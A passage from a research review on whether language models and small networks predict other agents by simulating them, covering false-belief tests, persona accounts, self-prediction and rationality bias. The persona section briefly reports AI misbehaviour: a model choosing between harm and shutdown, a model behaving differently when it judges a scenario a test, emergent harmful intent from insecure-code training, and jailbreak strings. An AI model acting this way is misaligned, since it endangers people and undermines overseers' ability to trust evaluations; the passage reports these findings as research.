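Another possible sign of simulation is overlap between a network's activity for itself and for others, as in mirror neurons. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025), a master's dissertation, reports this overlap in small networks that play a game called *Frog and Toad*. Two characters lose energy as they hop across rough ground. One that runs out is in "distress" and can't move until it catches a fly or the other character helps it. The network chooses whether Frog hops, jumps, leaps or helps.

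Wyrick generated about six million game states by random play, labelled each with a roughly optimal action and trained these networks to reproduce the labels, so they did not learn from reward either. In one network, which chose the labelled action 92% of the time, four of the 17 units in the first layer became more active when either Frog or Toad was in distress. One of these units had an average activity of 0.003 when neither was in distress, about 0.05 when Frog was, 0.04 when Toad was and 0.13 when both were.

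The way the game encodes distress could produce this result by itself. A hopping Frog appears in the input as a 4 and a hopping Toad as a 5, but either character in distress appears as a 9. A unit that responds to 9s will therefore respond to either character's distress, and more strongly when both are in distress, without representing anything about self or other. Wyrick's measure of overlap also peaked early in training and then fell as the networks improved, which would make sense if they first learned to detect distress and then learned whose it was.

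Wyrick traces connections from these units to the action "leap" and describes this as a self-preservation circuit. Another circuit connects the same units, along with units that respond more to Toad's distress, to the action "help", which Wyrick interprets as a form of empathy. But he inferred both circuits from connection strengths and did not switch off the units to see whether Frog stopped helping. The networks also never had to predict what Toad would do, so overlap in them could not show that they predict by simulation.

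Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, studied patterns of activity shared between two brains instead of within one. They recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of pairs of freely interacting mice and searched for patterns in one mouse that rose and fell together with patterns in the other. These shared patterns accounted for about 30% of the variation in activity among inhibitory neurons, compared with about 5% among excitatory neurons. The researchers found no significant shared patterns when a divider separated the mice.

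They applied the same analysis to artificial agents and found that shared patterns emerged as the agents began to interact socially. Disrupting the parts of the networks that contributed to these patterns substantially reduced the agents' social actions. Unlike the Overcooked probes and Wyrick's analysis, this provides causal evidence that those parts matter for social behaviour.

However, two networks can have correlated activity without either predicting the other. When one agent chases and the other runs away, their networks' activity will rise and fall together because each agent is reacting to the other's movements. Zhang and colleagues find that the shared activity in the inhibitory neurons reflects the behaviour of both animals, but these neurons, like mirror neurons, may respond to what a partner is doing now without predicting its next choice.

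UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* quotes the much broader claim that the work has identified "a fundamental principle" of how any intelligent system processes social information. Results from mice and one group's artificial agents are too narrow to support that claim, especially since some correlation is expected whenever two systems respond to each other.

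The same laboratory's next study comes closer to prediction because its task depends on timing. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into separate ports within 0.75 seconds of each other to earn water. They also trained pairs of recurrent networks on a similar task. Successful artificial agents learned to wait when their partner was far away, and their networks came to represent more information about the partner. Some units signalled "hold" and others "proceed", and disrupting these units made the agents worse at cooperating.

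An agent could time its moves with the rule "wait until the partner is close", which requires knowing where the partner is but not predicting its next move. The "hold" and "proceed" units also encode the agent's own decision, so disrupting them would spoil its timing however it kept track of its partner. If the agent were simulating its partner, disrupting these units should also change what it expects the partner to do. Researchers could test this by training a probe to predict the partner's next move, then disrupting the units and checking whether the probe's predictions change.

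## Language models on belief-attribution tests

Language models can answer questions in words, so researchers test them with stories that psychologists use with children. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and can't see inside it. She reads the label, and the model has to say what she believes is in the bag. The right answer is "chocolate", although the model has just read that the bag contains popcorn. In another story, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model has to say where the owner will look for it. Both are versions of the false-belief task, the best-known test of *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about mental states.

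### What a correct answer can establish

A correct answer to a false-belief question shows that the model did more than report what is true in the story, but it doesn't show how the model reached the answer. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind largely because they mean different things by it. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it performs the same computation. For example, a lookup table can give the same products as a person who multiplies, for every problem in the table, without doing any multiplication.

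Hu and colleagues mention three computations that could infer what someone thinks from what she does: applying a theory of minds in reverse, simulating her with one's own decision-making, and linking visible features directly to mental states. All three can produce the answer "chocolate" when the label says "chocolate". A model could use learned knowledge that people trust labels when they can't see inside a container, work out what it would conclude from the label alone, or just repeat the label.

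A model can answer some questions correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne seeing, a model could say that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there.

A model may also correctly predict what another agent will do without using the prediction. Riemer and colleagues (2025) found that language models could reliably predict that an opponent in rock, paper, scissors would keep playing rock, but struggled to adapt their own play. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a gap between literal and functional theory of mind. *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* (2026) therefore uses an interactive task in which the model has to persuade someone to choose one of three policy proposals.

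### When the story changes slightly

Early results conflicted. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 forty new false-belief tasks, written by an assistant who did not know his hypothesis. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. But in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks, such as making a mislabeled bag of popcorn transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that the character believed the label.

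In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) applied such changes systematically. They wrote seven basic stories and up to ten altered versions of each, and generated 1,088 questions from them. They tested six open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Mixtral 8x7B, Yi 34B and DBRX. Each model answered once directly and once after writing down, sentence by sentence, what the character believed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the false-belief questions for some of the changes.

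| Change to the story | Six models, direct | Six models, step by step | Llama 3 70B, direct | Llama 3 70B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 89.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7 | 78.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Question about another character | 71.5 | 77.1 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Known trickster gives information | 36.1 | 61.1 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Transparent container | 38.9 | 43.5 | 42.9 | 57.1 |
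| Different preposition, such as "on" for "in" | 32.9 | 24.2 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Belief follows from someone's tastes | 37.6 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 57.1 |

Irrelevant details lowered accuracy only a little, but changes to what the character could see lowered it a lot. Asked directly about transparent containers, Mixtral was right only 7.1% of the time. Guessing between two foods would give the right answer about half the time, so Mixtral was probably answering as though the container were still opaque. Judging from the percentages, each model probably answered at most about 14 questions of each kind, so a single answer can move a score by seven points or more, and small differences between models mean little.

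Models that wrote down the right sequence of beliefs were more likely to give the right final answer, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58. This doesn't show that writing down the beliefs led to the right answers, because models are more likely to get both right when the story is easy.

The wrong answers in the two stories also seem to reflect different errors. In the story about tastes, Esther has told her parents that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she likes. They give her a closed box with a note saying that she will like it, but it contains liquorice. She should expect truffles, so a model that answers "liquorice" makes an egocentric error. In the story about the transparent bag, the tempting wrong answer is what the label says, which the model knows is false. A simulator that failed to set aside its own knowledge would answer "liquorice" in the first story, but it would follow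 the label in the second only if it had misjudged what the character could see.

Failing an altered task doesn't prove that a model can't reason about beliefs. Hu and colleagues point out that the model may instead have failed to work out what transparency implies. They also cite an experiment in which people did worse on altered tasks, though not as badly as the models. Nickel and colleagues have no human results for their altered stories. Success can also be misleading, because a company may train a model on published examples that the model used to fail.

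To avoid this problem, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used newly written altered stories to test GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all generate reasoning before they answer. All four passed the standard test in which an object moves while its owner is away, and they did well on most of the altered stories. The exceptions were again stories with a transparent container or with an object lying in plain view on something instead of inside it. GPT-5 got half marks on the first kind and none on the second, and the other three got none on either.

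In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase, where it is still visible. Claude's reasoning summary described this as a classic false-belief task, and Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such stories are hard to solve without picturing the scene.

With its reasoning switched off, Claude did worse on the other altered stories. It said that Jake believed the misleading label on a shoebox, even though Jake had put toys in the box and written the label himself. When asked why, it changed its answer. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models find the right answer more reliably, but doesn't give them a fundamentally new way of thinking about minds. Newer versions of these models exist and may not make the same mistakes.

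More reasoning can also make a model attribute false beliefs too often. De Haan and colleagues reproduce earlier results from a benchmark that also includes true beliefs, where the character knows where the object is. When OpenAI's o3-mini used high instead of low reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true ones, leaving its average at 64%.

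GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones, as an egocentric predictor would. Not all reasoning models follow o3-mini's pattern. With more effort, o1's accuracy rose from 37% to 49% on true beliefs and barely changed on false ones. At high effort, o3-mini would look almost perfect on a test with only false beliefs.

### What language statistics can explain

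Written language contains many clues to what people believe, and a model might pass false-belief tasks by learning those clues. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked how much of people's performance such learning could explain. They tested 41 open-weight models, whose connection strengths are public, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

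In one of their stories, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. In some versions he is away when she does this, and in others he is there. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible endings:

log odds = ln P(garage) − ln P(fridge)

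If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.3 and "fridge" 0.1, the log odds of "garage" over "fridge" are ln 3, or about 1.1. They should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. The researchers used 12 stories with 16 versions each, and varied the order in which the text mentions the two places. Half of the versions involve a true belief, so a model that always favours the original location scores only 50%.

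In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character knew about the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The 613 people who each read one story were right 82.7% of the time. No model's log odds fully accounted for people's answers, because whether the character knew about the move still helped predict those answers after the researchers controlled for the log odds.

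Like people, the models chose the original location more often when the last sentence said that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere than when it said that he "looks for" it there. Writers often use "thinks" for uncertain or false beliefs, so a model could learn to associate the word with mistakes. The size of this effect in people was near the middle of the models' range, so Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics could explain it. What the character knew had a larger effect on people than on any of the models.

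This gap doesn't show that people simulate, because they could instead have a better theory of minds or keep better track of the story. Language models learn from language statistics, and a network could learn to predict text by developing simulation, a separate model of other agents or a set of rules, so language statistics are not an alternative to simulation. The sample leaves out the leading closed models, so 74.5% is not a limit on what training on text can achieve.

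### Whether a model's answers fit together

A language model could answer many separate questions correctly without a general understanding of how minds work. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether GPT-4o has a single causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, even one that differs from people's. They tested the May 2024 version in November 2024.

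In their fruit task, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o is told what is in each container, what Jason believes is in it and which fruit he likes, and predicts which container he will open. The researchers tried all 243 combinations and compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of several simple programs. The closest match was a program that takes beliefs, desires and distance into account. That program picks the nearby box 85% of the time, so a model could often match it by always picking the box. However, GPT-4o's predictions matched those of a program that always picks the box less closely.

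The researchers then replaced the fruit with film genres and the distance with waiting time, so the character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Every situation in the fruit task has an exact counterpart in the film task, so a general model of minds should give matching answers. GPT-4o's predictions in the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

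Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether these backward inferences agreed with GPT-4o's own predictions. The two should be connected by Bayes' rule:

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

Suppose Jason believes the box contains apples and the basket contains oranges, which he likes. GPT-4o gives a probability of 0.9 that he will cross the room if he dislikes apples, and 0.1 if he likes them. If both attitudes are equally likely beforehand and he crosses the room, GPT-4o should be 90% confident that he dislikes apples. The researchers expected near-perfect agreement between the inferences implied by GPT-4o's predictions and those it actually made, but it fell short in both tasks. It also fell short on a more lenient test, which required only that it predict the observed action from the mental state it had inferred.

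Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences, but imperfect agreement between the two doesn't show that. They also have no human results for comparison. Walking 50 steps is not obviously as unpleasant as waiting another 85 minutes, so people with a good theory of mind might also answer the two tasks differently.

The results are evidence against a single abstract theory, but not against simulation, because a simulator's predictions are only as coherent as its own choices. If GPT-4o would itself choose differently with fruit than with films, simulating Jason would produce the same difference in its predictions about him. Asking it to make every choice for itself would show whether its predictions follow its own preferences. A simulator might also predict actions well but infer mental states badly, because inferring them by simulation requires trying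 out many possible beliefs and desires, as the coin-game agent does with goals.

### Asking for the character's viewpoint

Some researchers prompt models to do something like simulation. SimToM (Wilf and colleagues, 2024) has the model reduce a story to what the character knows and then answer the question from what remains. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method called prefilling. They write the opening words of the model's answer, such as "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", and let the model continue.

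The tests use multiple-choice questions about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, based on conversations in ToMATO and stories in ToMBench. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no added opening, with "Let's think step-by-step", and with the opening about the character's shoes.

| Model | Questions | No opening | "Step-by-step" | "Shoes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ToMATO | 65.5 | 65.1 | 67.6 |
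| Mistral 7B | ToMBench | 49.3 | 48.1 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMATO | 54.9 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMBench | 49.2 | 54.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | ToMATO | 81.4 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | ToMBench | 66.0 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

Llama 3 8B gained the most, but the step-by-step opening alone produced 9.1 of the 12.6 points it gained on ToMATO. The much larger Llama 3 70B gained only about two points on each set. OpenAI's models did not support prefilling, so the researchers put the sentence in the prompt instead. This barely changed GPT-4o mini's score on ToMATO and lowered its score on ToMBench from 60.2% to 56.3%.

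The character's name seems to matter. In a separate comparison on ToMATO, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 29.4% when the opening referred to "others' shoes", and to 16.2% with "shoes of others". But guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the 16.2% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Such failures would be weak evidence of whose viewpoint it took.

Asking a model to take a character's viewpoint changes what it writes before its answer, and the answer depends on that text. Even a large gain from this prompt therefore doesn't show that the model simulates without being asked. It is some evidence that the model usually doesn't, because the prompt should make little difference if the model already took the character's viewpoint reliably. A small gain could mean either that the model already does so or that the prompt has little effect.

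Even when the prompt works, the language model may not be simulating Sally. A system that predicts people's behaviour using a separate model of them would also benefit from first identifying what Sally saw. In ordinary writing, a phrase like "in Sally's shoes" tends to introduce an account of her thoughts, so it may direct the language model to what it has learned about people in her position. SimToM is closer to simulation because the language model draws its own conclusions from what Sally knows and attributes them to her, but SimToM's prompts specify those steps.

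De Haan and colleagues report that Claude's reasoning summaries sometimes describe what different characters believe, unasked. This is better evidence that a model takes other viewpoints unprompted. However, a model that used a theory of minds rather than simulating them would track the same beliefs, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

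## How language models predict agents unlike themselves and agents of growing complexity

To test whether a language model's wrong predictions lean towards its own choices, researchers first have to know what it would choose. This is hard to establish because the model can answer as a careful accountant or a reckless gambler, depending on the prompt, and each character chooses differently.

In a hypothetical experiment, a model chooses between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $120. In its usual role as an assistant, it gambles 90% of the time. When the prompt describes it as a cautious pensioner, it gambles 20% of the time. It then predicts that a woman will gamble 75% of the time, but she does so 60% of the time. The error leans towards the assistant's choices and away from the pensioner's, so it is egocentric only if the assistant counts as the predictor.

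### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, gives one account of whose choices a language model's answers express. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network learns to continue text by and about all kinds of people, and to do this well it has to model what the people in the text believe and want. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies users read. On this account, a user who asks the model to choose for itself gets the Assistant's choice.

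Training models to write insecure code also led them to express a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is only following instructions, so the training changes how the model represents the Assistant's character. A pattern of network activity that marks the Assistant also exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

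Some of what language models do doesn't look like the behaviour of any character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and meaningless strings of text can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant. This explanation may be right, but it makes their account hard to refute, because any behaviour that doesn't fit the character could count as a poor portrayal.

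They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network might have alien goals of its own and only play the Assistant. At the other, it might have no goals and run characters as an operating system runs programs. In between, it might have a simple mechanism for switching characters, and the switching could serve a goal that none of the characters has.

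*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post, argues that language models are not mere simulators, because a mere simulator has no stable core and training increasingly gives models one. It argues that a model comes to predict its own behaviour and then acts as it predicts. The post also cites an experiment in which a model had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the identity in the model's instructions affected its choice about as much as changing its goal did. A model prompted to play a character can therefore behave very differently from the default assistant.

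### Three candidates for the self

The default assistant is the easiest candidate to measure because researchers can ask it to choose, but its choice may depend on what it infers they expect. The same post describes research by Google DeepMind on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognised test scenarios as artificial. The model behaved well when it classified a scenario as a trap, but when it classified one as a puzzle or a simulation, it might conclude that the unethical option was expected. A policy measured in such a test might not be the one the model uses to predict another agent.

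A prompted character is useful because researchers can change it without retraining the network. If the model predicts more caution in others when it plays a pensioner, the character's policy seems to influence the model's predictions. However, the model may only be writing what a pensioner would say about other people. A model that portrays an egocentric character will produce egocentric errors even if it doesn't use simulation to predict anyone.

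The pretrained model is the hardest to treat as a self. Its policy is the distribution of choices that its training text makes likely, which probably resembles an average writer's. So errors biased towards this policy would look the same as errors from a separate model of people in general.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the choice of candidate matters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply, which it dislikes. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it gave its preferred outcome a much higher probability, whereas its pretrained version typically gave each outcome about 50%.

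The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. This looks more like wishful thinking than an egocentric error, because a coin has no policy. Post-training may also have taught the network to expect stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers. Still, the effect is a good reason to use the default assistant as the main reference when testing a post-trained model, and to measure the other two for comparison.

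### Predicting oneself and another model

When a model predicts its own answers, the predictor and the target are the same. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared this case with one model predicting another. A typical question gives the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asks for the second character of the model's continuation. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model has to answer immediately, without writing the continuation first. The researchers check the answer by having the model continue the sentence in a separate conversation.

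Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32.6% of the time. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained other models on the same examples, so that these models had seen as much of the first model's behaviour as it had. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for two of the models.

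| Predictor | Target: Llama 3.1 70B | Target: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.4 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so the difference isn't due to one of them being more capable. It also isn't due to a lack of examples, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. After training on its single most likely answer to each prompt, Llama could also estimate how often it would give each of several answers, even though the training examples didn't include those frequencies.

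In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This changed its answers to other prompts too. The new training included no questions asking it to predict its own answers. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. If it predicted itself from a fixed store of facts about its habits, its predictions should have kept matching the old answers. But any retraining may change a model's knowledge of its answers along with the answers themselves.

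Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first working out "Fuji" internally and then picking out its second letter, but they did not test this mechanism. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared in some tasks. Llama was right 74.5% of the time when predicting its own behavior, such as whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

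A model that simulates itself may still predict others differently. If GPT-4o simulates Llama, many of its wrong answers about Llama should correctly describe what GPT-4o itself would have written, but the accuracy figures don't show whether they do.

### Predicting a near twin

Llama and GPT-4o differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why each predicts itself better. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model should be compared with a very similar one. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in their random seed.

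They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured its preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model gave the two sentences. The other was the model's answers to questions such as which sentence was better English. They then checked how well each model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences and those of every other model.

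Models' stated preferences matched the probabilities only weakly, with correlations no higher than 0.25. A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The match with unrelated models was slightly weaker, by about 0.03. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, found the same pattern.

Song and colleagues conclude that the models have no privileged access to themselves, and that similarity may explain the results in *Looking Inward*. But they did not train their models in self-prediction or ask one model what another would say. Their study therefore tests whether models can report their own preferences, and is only indirectly about predicting other agents.

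The lack of a special advantage in predicting oneself is less of a problem for simulation than for introspection. A simulator should predict a near twin almost as well as itself, because its own policy is nearly right for both. If it doesn't correct for differences between itself and the target, its accuracy should decline as the target becomes less similar. However, models trained on similar text may also share learned knowledge, which would produce the same decline.

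Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a larger drop in accuracy when the predictor and target were different models. In one task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The predictor must say whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. After training, a copy of Qwen3-8B was completely right about the original 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The copy could have worked out its own answer without the hint and attributed it to the original, which would be simulation. Llama could have done the same, but its answer would have matched the original's less often.

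Another task was to describe what kind of text activates a given pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, and two close relatives scored 77.0 and 77.1. The less similar Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the smaller model's activity into the larger one's format. Much of the larger model's difficulty therefore came from reading activity in an unfamiliar format, which a model doesn't have to do when it predicts someone from a description.

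Prediction accuracy seems to fall as models become less alike, though the drop is small or absent among closely related models. The scores don't show the direction of the errors. In 2026, researchers were still debating whether models have privileged access to themselves. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites both *Mechanisms of introspective awareness* and *Can LLMs introspect? A reality check*.

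### Expecting people to be rational

Language models' errors about people do have a clear direction: the models overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. It defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $120 has an expected value of $60, so it is the rational choice over a sure $50, though many people would rather have the $50.

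When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated with this rule at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with those choices at 0.61, so it was often wrong, and its errors leaned towards the rational option. When the researchers asked what "you" would choose, GPT-4o's answers correlated with the rule at 0.90.

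Egocentric error would produce this pattern, but the model could also have learned it from text. Editing removes mistakes in reasoning from books and articles, so people may look more rational in them than they are. People also overestimate each other's rationality. In a second task, Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what someone likes from what he chose, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. People who expect others to be rational but often choose irrationally themselves are not projecting their own choices, and a language model could have learned this mistaken expectation from what they write.

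GPT-4o also predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people, and its predictions for monkeys were closer to what people actually chose. Simulation without correction would have produced the same predictions for both, so GPT-4o must at least have adjusted for what it had learned about monkeys.

The question about "you" was also meant to make the model stand in for a human participant, so the answers may belong to a prompted character and not to the default assistant. And if GPT-4o makes its own choices by calculating expected values, and predicts people's choices by doing the same calculation for them, it is both using a theory of rational choice and simulating, as Fodor's view of human decisions would imply.

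Models that don't choose rationally would make a better test. *LLM economicus* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo misjudges the probabilities of losses more than people do, though the models it tested were more rational than people about gains. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions of people had an overall correlation of 0.93 with the rational rule. If its predictions follow the rule as closely for losses alone, GPT-4 Turbo doesn't predict that people will make its own mistakes.

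Gemma-2-9B-Instruct has more unusual preferences. According to *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), they fit neither expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, nor prospect theory, a leading account of how people actually choose. If the model predicted that people share these preferences, neither writing about rationality nor ordinary knowledge of people would easily explain why.

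Differences between models can also help show whether they project their own tendencies onto others. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that Claude was more willing to take risks than GPT and Gemini. If all three project, Claude should expect the same people to take more risks than GPT and Gemini expect. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models are more inclined to cooperate than people, so a model that projects should expect people to cooperate more than they do.

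Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models become larger or more advanced, their answers become more human-like in tasks about preferences, while large, advanced models often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs. A larger model that projects should therefore be better at predicting what people prefer, but still overrate how well they reason about probabilities. For now, the evidence from monkeys and the close match with people's own inferences make learning from text the more likely explanation, though some projection could also be present.

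### Beliefs about beliefs

Targets can also be hard to predict because they are thinking about other agents. "Anna thinks the shop is shut" describes a first-order belief, and "Ben thinks that Anna thinks the shop is shut" describes a second-order one. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models and a group of adults on new questions of this kind. GPT-4 performed about as well as the adults overall and better than them on sixth-order questions. Flan-PaLM, a Google model, came close to the adults' level.

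To simulate a sixth-order belief, a model would have to imagine Ben imagining Anna, and so on through six minds. Errors would build up along the way, so accuracy should fall steadily with each order. But accuracy would fall in the same way if the model merely lost track of long sentences.

GPT-4 may outperform adults because it can refer back to any word in the text, while a person has to hold six nested clauses in mind. It might also answer some questions by matching the nested clauses to statements in the story, without working out anyone's thoughts. Both explanations are simpler than supposing that GPT-4 is better at simulating other agents.

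More importantly, a higher order doesn't necessarily mean a more complex target, one that needs more computation to make its choice. Ben can believe something about Anna's beliefs because she told him, without planning anything. To vary target complexity, researchers need targets that have to calculate their choices.

### Guessing games

In a guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who picks at random averages 50. One who expects others to do that picks 33, and one who expects others to pick 33 picks 22. In general, a player who reasons k levels deep picks

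a_k = (2/3)^k × 50

so each guess can be converted into a depth of reasoning.

*The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) compared two versions of Claude with 298 people who had played the game in pairs. The 168 students guessed 34.73 on average, close to the first level, and the 130 experts guessed 21.72, close to the second. Depending on the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku's depth of reasoning differed from the people's by 0.02 to 1.26 levels, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the more capable model, by 0.95 to 2.82.

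If each model assumed that people reason as deeply as it does, Sonnet would therefore misjudge them by more than Haiku would. The guesses alone can't show whether this egocentric error occurs, because they record only each model's own choice and not the choice it expected from its opponent.

The two-player version has a further problem, because the lower number always wins. If the players pick 20 and 70, the average is 45 and the target number is 30, which is closer to 20. A player who notices this can pick 0 without thinking about the opponent, as 37.7% of the experts and 11.9% of the students did. With three players, the lowest number can lose. If they pick 0, 60 and 90, the target number is about 33 and the player with 60 wins, so predicting the others helps.

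Some of the agents that Trencsenyi and colleagues built do predict their opponent's guess, writing it down before they choose their own number. This step did not significantly affect how closely the agents' depth of reasoning matched people's, but it records expectations that researchers could use to test for simulation. They could compare each expectation with the guesses people made and with the agent's own guess when it plays without writing an expectation first. They could then replace the human opponents with programs that reason one, two or three levels deep, and see whether the agent's expectations follow the programs' depth or stay near its own.

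### Computation in the text and in the network

A language model can do more computation by writing out its reasoning, because each new piece of text can build on the earlier ones. Simulation could therefore happen inside the network before the model writes anything, or step by step in the text.

The models in *Looking Inward* had to make their predictions within the network, without writing out intermediate steps. That may be enough to work out one word, but not a film review, because each word of a review depends on the ones before it and needs its own run of the network. The models predicted the sentiment of their own reviews, the names of the main characters in their stories and the length of their responses no better than if they had always given the most common answer. Binder and colleagues note that self-simulation would explain this limit. But a separate model could fail for a similar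 reason, since small early choices can change a whole story.

When a model writes out its reasoning, the length of the text could measure effort, as response times do in people. If the model simulates a target in the text, it should write more when the target looks further ahead, but it might also write more about any problem that looks difficult. The text also may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. Before Li and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer about half the time.

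Written reasoning can also create a bias that the network's immediate answers don't have. When GPT-4 Turbo predicted people's gambles without reasoning first, its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the rational rule, and it sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. With step-by-step reasoning, it expected people to be far more rational. The correlation with the rational rule rose to 0.93, but the correlation with people's actual choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. A test for egocentric error should therefore compare predictions made with written reasoning to the model's own choices made with written reasoning, and immediate predictions to immediate choices. Otherwise, we could mistake an effect of written reasoning for a difference between how the model predicts others and how it chooses for itself.

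## What interventions inside language models show

A language model's answers, and even its written reasoning, don't establish how it reached a prediction. So some researchers change the activity inside a model while it answers questions about what a character believes. One of these experiments tests directly for simulation.

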